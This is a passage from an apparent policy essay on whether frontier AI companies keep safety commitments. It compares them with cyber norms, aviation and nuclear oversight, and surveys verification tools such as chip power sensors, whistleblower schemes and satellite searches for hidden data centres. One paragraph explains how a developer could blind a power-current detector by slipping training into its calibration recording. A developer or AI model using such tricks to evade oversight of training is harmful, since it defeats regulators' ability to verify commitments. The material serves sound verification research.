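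Rewriting a commitment has one advantage over denying a violation, because people can see the change. Anthropic's changelog, for example, shows what the company gave up and when. But counting broken promises will make companies look better than they should, since a company that changes a promise before violating it is not counted as breaking it. Anyone who measures compliance should compare a company's conduct with the original wording as well as the current one.

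Some revisions are improvements. NATO's 2023 revision made its pledge stricter, and some tests in early AI frameworks turned out to be poor measures of danger. The evidence is fairly strong for Anthropic but thin for the industry as a whole.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, now under way, is the next test. If the new version keeps or tightens the requirement for safeguards during development, even though meeting it now takes OpenAI time and computing power, that will count against the prediction. A few more such cases, from companies under similar pressure, would refute it.

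### Law makes the effects last

European cyber security has improved most reliably where the law defines duties and assigns someone to enforce them. AI may also be moving toward enforceable legal duties, now that California, New York and the EU require some companies to publish safety frameworks.

NATO's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence is a counterexample, because it was voluntary and the allies eventually met it, though only after a decade and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Legislators may also choose to enact promises that companies already keep, which would make the law look more effective than it is.

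The evidence for this prediction is moderate for promises to build or report something. There is hardly any evidence about promises of restraint, because none of the cyber cases includes a law that stopped a government's hackers. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both too recent for anyone to say much about their relative strengths.

The new laws will not cover some developers of powerful models. The prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, those developers publish, update and follow safety frameworks as reliably as the companies the laws cover.

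### Easier to punish than states, harder to watch

In some ways, companies are easier to hold to a promise than governments. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, regulators can demand its documents, and its employees can resign in protest. Few courts can do anything about another country's military hackers, and an officer who reveals what they do risks prison.

There are also far fewer frontier AI companies than states. Six companies signed the accord, while every UN member has endorsed the cyber norms. Each company can keep track of what the other five do, and a single refusal is easy to notice.

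Pressure from staff, investors and courts has not always been enough to restrain AI companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites reports that leading companies suppressed whistleblowers, rushed out products and fell short of promises to invest in safety.

The main argument against expecting more of companies than of states is that AI training happens in secret. A cyber attack has victims, and security companies track the hackers. No outsider has a comparable view of AI training. The nearest equivalent to the security companies might be the firms that rent out computing power, but several of them also build models or own shares in the companies they would be watching.

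Companies also give up more than governments do when they exercise restraint. In an ordinary year, a government loses very little by not attacking its neighbour's power grid, while a company that withholds a finished model loses sales every day and may lose its lead over competitors.

Competition also moves faster in AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. The eleven UN norms have not changed since 2015, but an AI safety framework could be out of date before an auditor finishes checking whether the company follows it.

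Enforcement therefore tends to fail at different points for states and companies. Investigators identified who had attacked the Polish energy sites within months, but it was difficult to find a penalty large enough to matter. Governments have many ways to penalise an AI company, even if the American government is reluctant to use them, but they may never learn that the company broke its promise. For AI, the most important term to improve in the earlier calculation of when a breach is worthwhile is the probability of detection. Some remedies from cyber diplomacy, such as joint public accusations, would do little to raise it.

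### Cyber policy or aviation and nuclear power as the model

In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a Paris Peace Forum report from early 2025, Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that cyber policy is a better model for governing AI than aviation, chemical or nuclear governance, because cyber and AI technologies both change quickly and have similar foundations. They drew on five expert workshops and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America.

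They credit cyber diplomacy with building trust through consensus, establishing that international law applies online, giving companies and civil society a larger role, and producing practical cooperation, such as a 68-member initiative against ransomware. They also say the talks were slow, struggled to decide which threats mattered most, produced overlapping rules, and did little to enforce them.

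The achievements are mainly in how states talk and work together. None involved a government giving up an attack because of a norm, which is consistent with the record of the UN norms and the Paris Call. Rice and Lindsey Curtet recognise this problem. They think governments publicly attribute attacks too rarely to deter them, and they favour mandatory reporting of AI breaches and misuse.

Their report is of limited use for predicting whether developers will keep promises about their own models, because it covers people who misuse AI and not models that malfunction. It argues that AI governance concentrates on developers and overlooks users. Its evidence that users can be traced is useful on hacking: Google and OpenAI have linked some misuse of their models to particular hacking groups. Microsoft, which develops AI, helped fund the report and contributed to it, and would benefit if users took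 on more of the responsibility.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, examines aviation and nuclear power instead. It finds that groups of companies were key to improving safety in both industries. It draws four lessons from each industry and makes five recommendations for AI industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

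The two studies disagree about whom to rely on. Rice and Lindsey Curtet want governments, companies and civil society to work together in international forums, with some compulsory reporting. Simpson and colleagues expect more from voluntary cooperation within the industry, which can use the companies' own expertise. AI Frontiers supports the Paris report in part on the choice of model, since it considers nuclear power technology too slow-moving to be a good guide. It suggests looking at financial markets, where risks also change quickly.

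Aviation suggests a way to reconcile them. In an article for CircleID, a pilot describes reporting a problem to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which sends reports to NASA, an agency with no power to punish pilots. The system protected the pilot's identity, and prompt reporting gave the pilot limited immunity for an unintended violation. People will report their own mistakes on terms like these, but the immunity is valuable only because a regulator could otherwise penalise them.

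Nuclear power also had government oversight. The American regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant in the country since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). In a blog post on liability, Reddy writes that a reactor accident could cost far more than the reactor's operator owned, and that liability beyond that amount gave the operator no reason to spend more on safety. Reddy credits insurance and liability rules with easing this problem. An AI company whose model caused a catastrophe might be in the same position as the reactor operator.

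The voluntary schemes in these two industries worked alongside regulators with real powers. The UN norms never had such regulators, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of lessons. Voluntary cooperation has a better record when it supplements law than when it replaces it. AI companies are now somewhere between these two situations, as the first laws on safety frameworks take effect.

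Aviation is the better model for reporting incidents, and AI companies could fairly soon adopt something like NASA's role in collecting those reports. Cyber norms are more like a promise to hold back a model, because in both cases whoever makes the promise fears that a rival will take advantage of it.

### How outsiders could check what the chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that there is nothing equivalent to measure for AI capabilities. Most verification research therefore focuses on the computing that AI needs. Much of it is aimed at treaties, though Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say their methods could also apply to domestic regulation of companies.

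Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two. An inspector must check that a company used its declared computing power as it says, and that it has no undeclared computing power. They propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
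- work by national intelligence agencies

Whistleblower programmes could start now. Companies or states could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers have made a lot more progress.

A recent experiment suggests what the sensors might do. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned what permitted work looked like, in this case idling and running a finished model. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of forbidden training among the permitted work. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

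Earlier detectors learned from examples of AI training, and some did badly against tricks missing from those examples. In one study, detection fell to 43 percent. Kimpson's software needs no such examples, but it needs a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used for calibration, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm. A company could therefore hide that kind of training by cheating for about 90 seconds while inspectors were calibrating the software.

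A reliable version could help outsiders check a pause such as OpenAI's in September, when sensors might have shown whether the company's chips were training anything. Sensors would have had more trouble distinguishing evaluation from serving customers, because both consist of running a finished model. Kimpson's experiment used a small model and did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers. Companies would want to see the method work on thousands of chips before relying on it.

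*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, as raw evidence of how a company used them, but it does not try to solve the problem of hidden chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals and conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total.

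Hidden data centres matter more for a treaty with a secretive government than for the accord. The accord's six signatories are large, well-known companies that would have to hide a big data centre from their own staff, suppliers and accountants.

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Power sensors would be little help in checking Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, because work on that scale would hardly show in their readings.

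Checking that promise would depend on people and records. Scher's 28 possible methods include permanent auditors inside companies, AI systems that review research code, regular statements signed by employees (for example, five from different divisions), and rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI companies employ many people who could notice a breach, so a similar scheme might make detection more likely at little cost.

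Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that is not ready. The auditors due by the end of December therefore need access more than new equipment. Baker and colleagues also suggest using voluntary company commitments to pilot the hardware methods. A company that planned a pause could let its auditor attach sensors to one group of chips and publish how well they worked.

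Better verification would help most with promises that depend on what competitors do, such as Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. If companies could verify each other's pauses, each would risk less by stopping, and a joint slowdown would be easier to agree on and maintain.

These methods would still show only how a company used its chips. A sensor could confirm that training had stopped, but not whether it should have stopped a month earlier, because that depends on how dangerous the model is.
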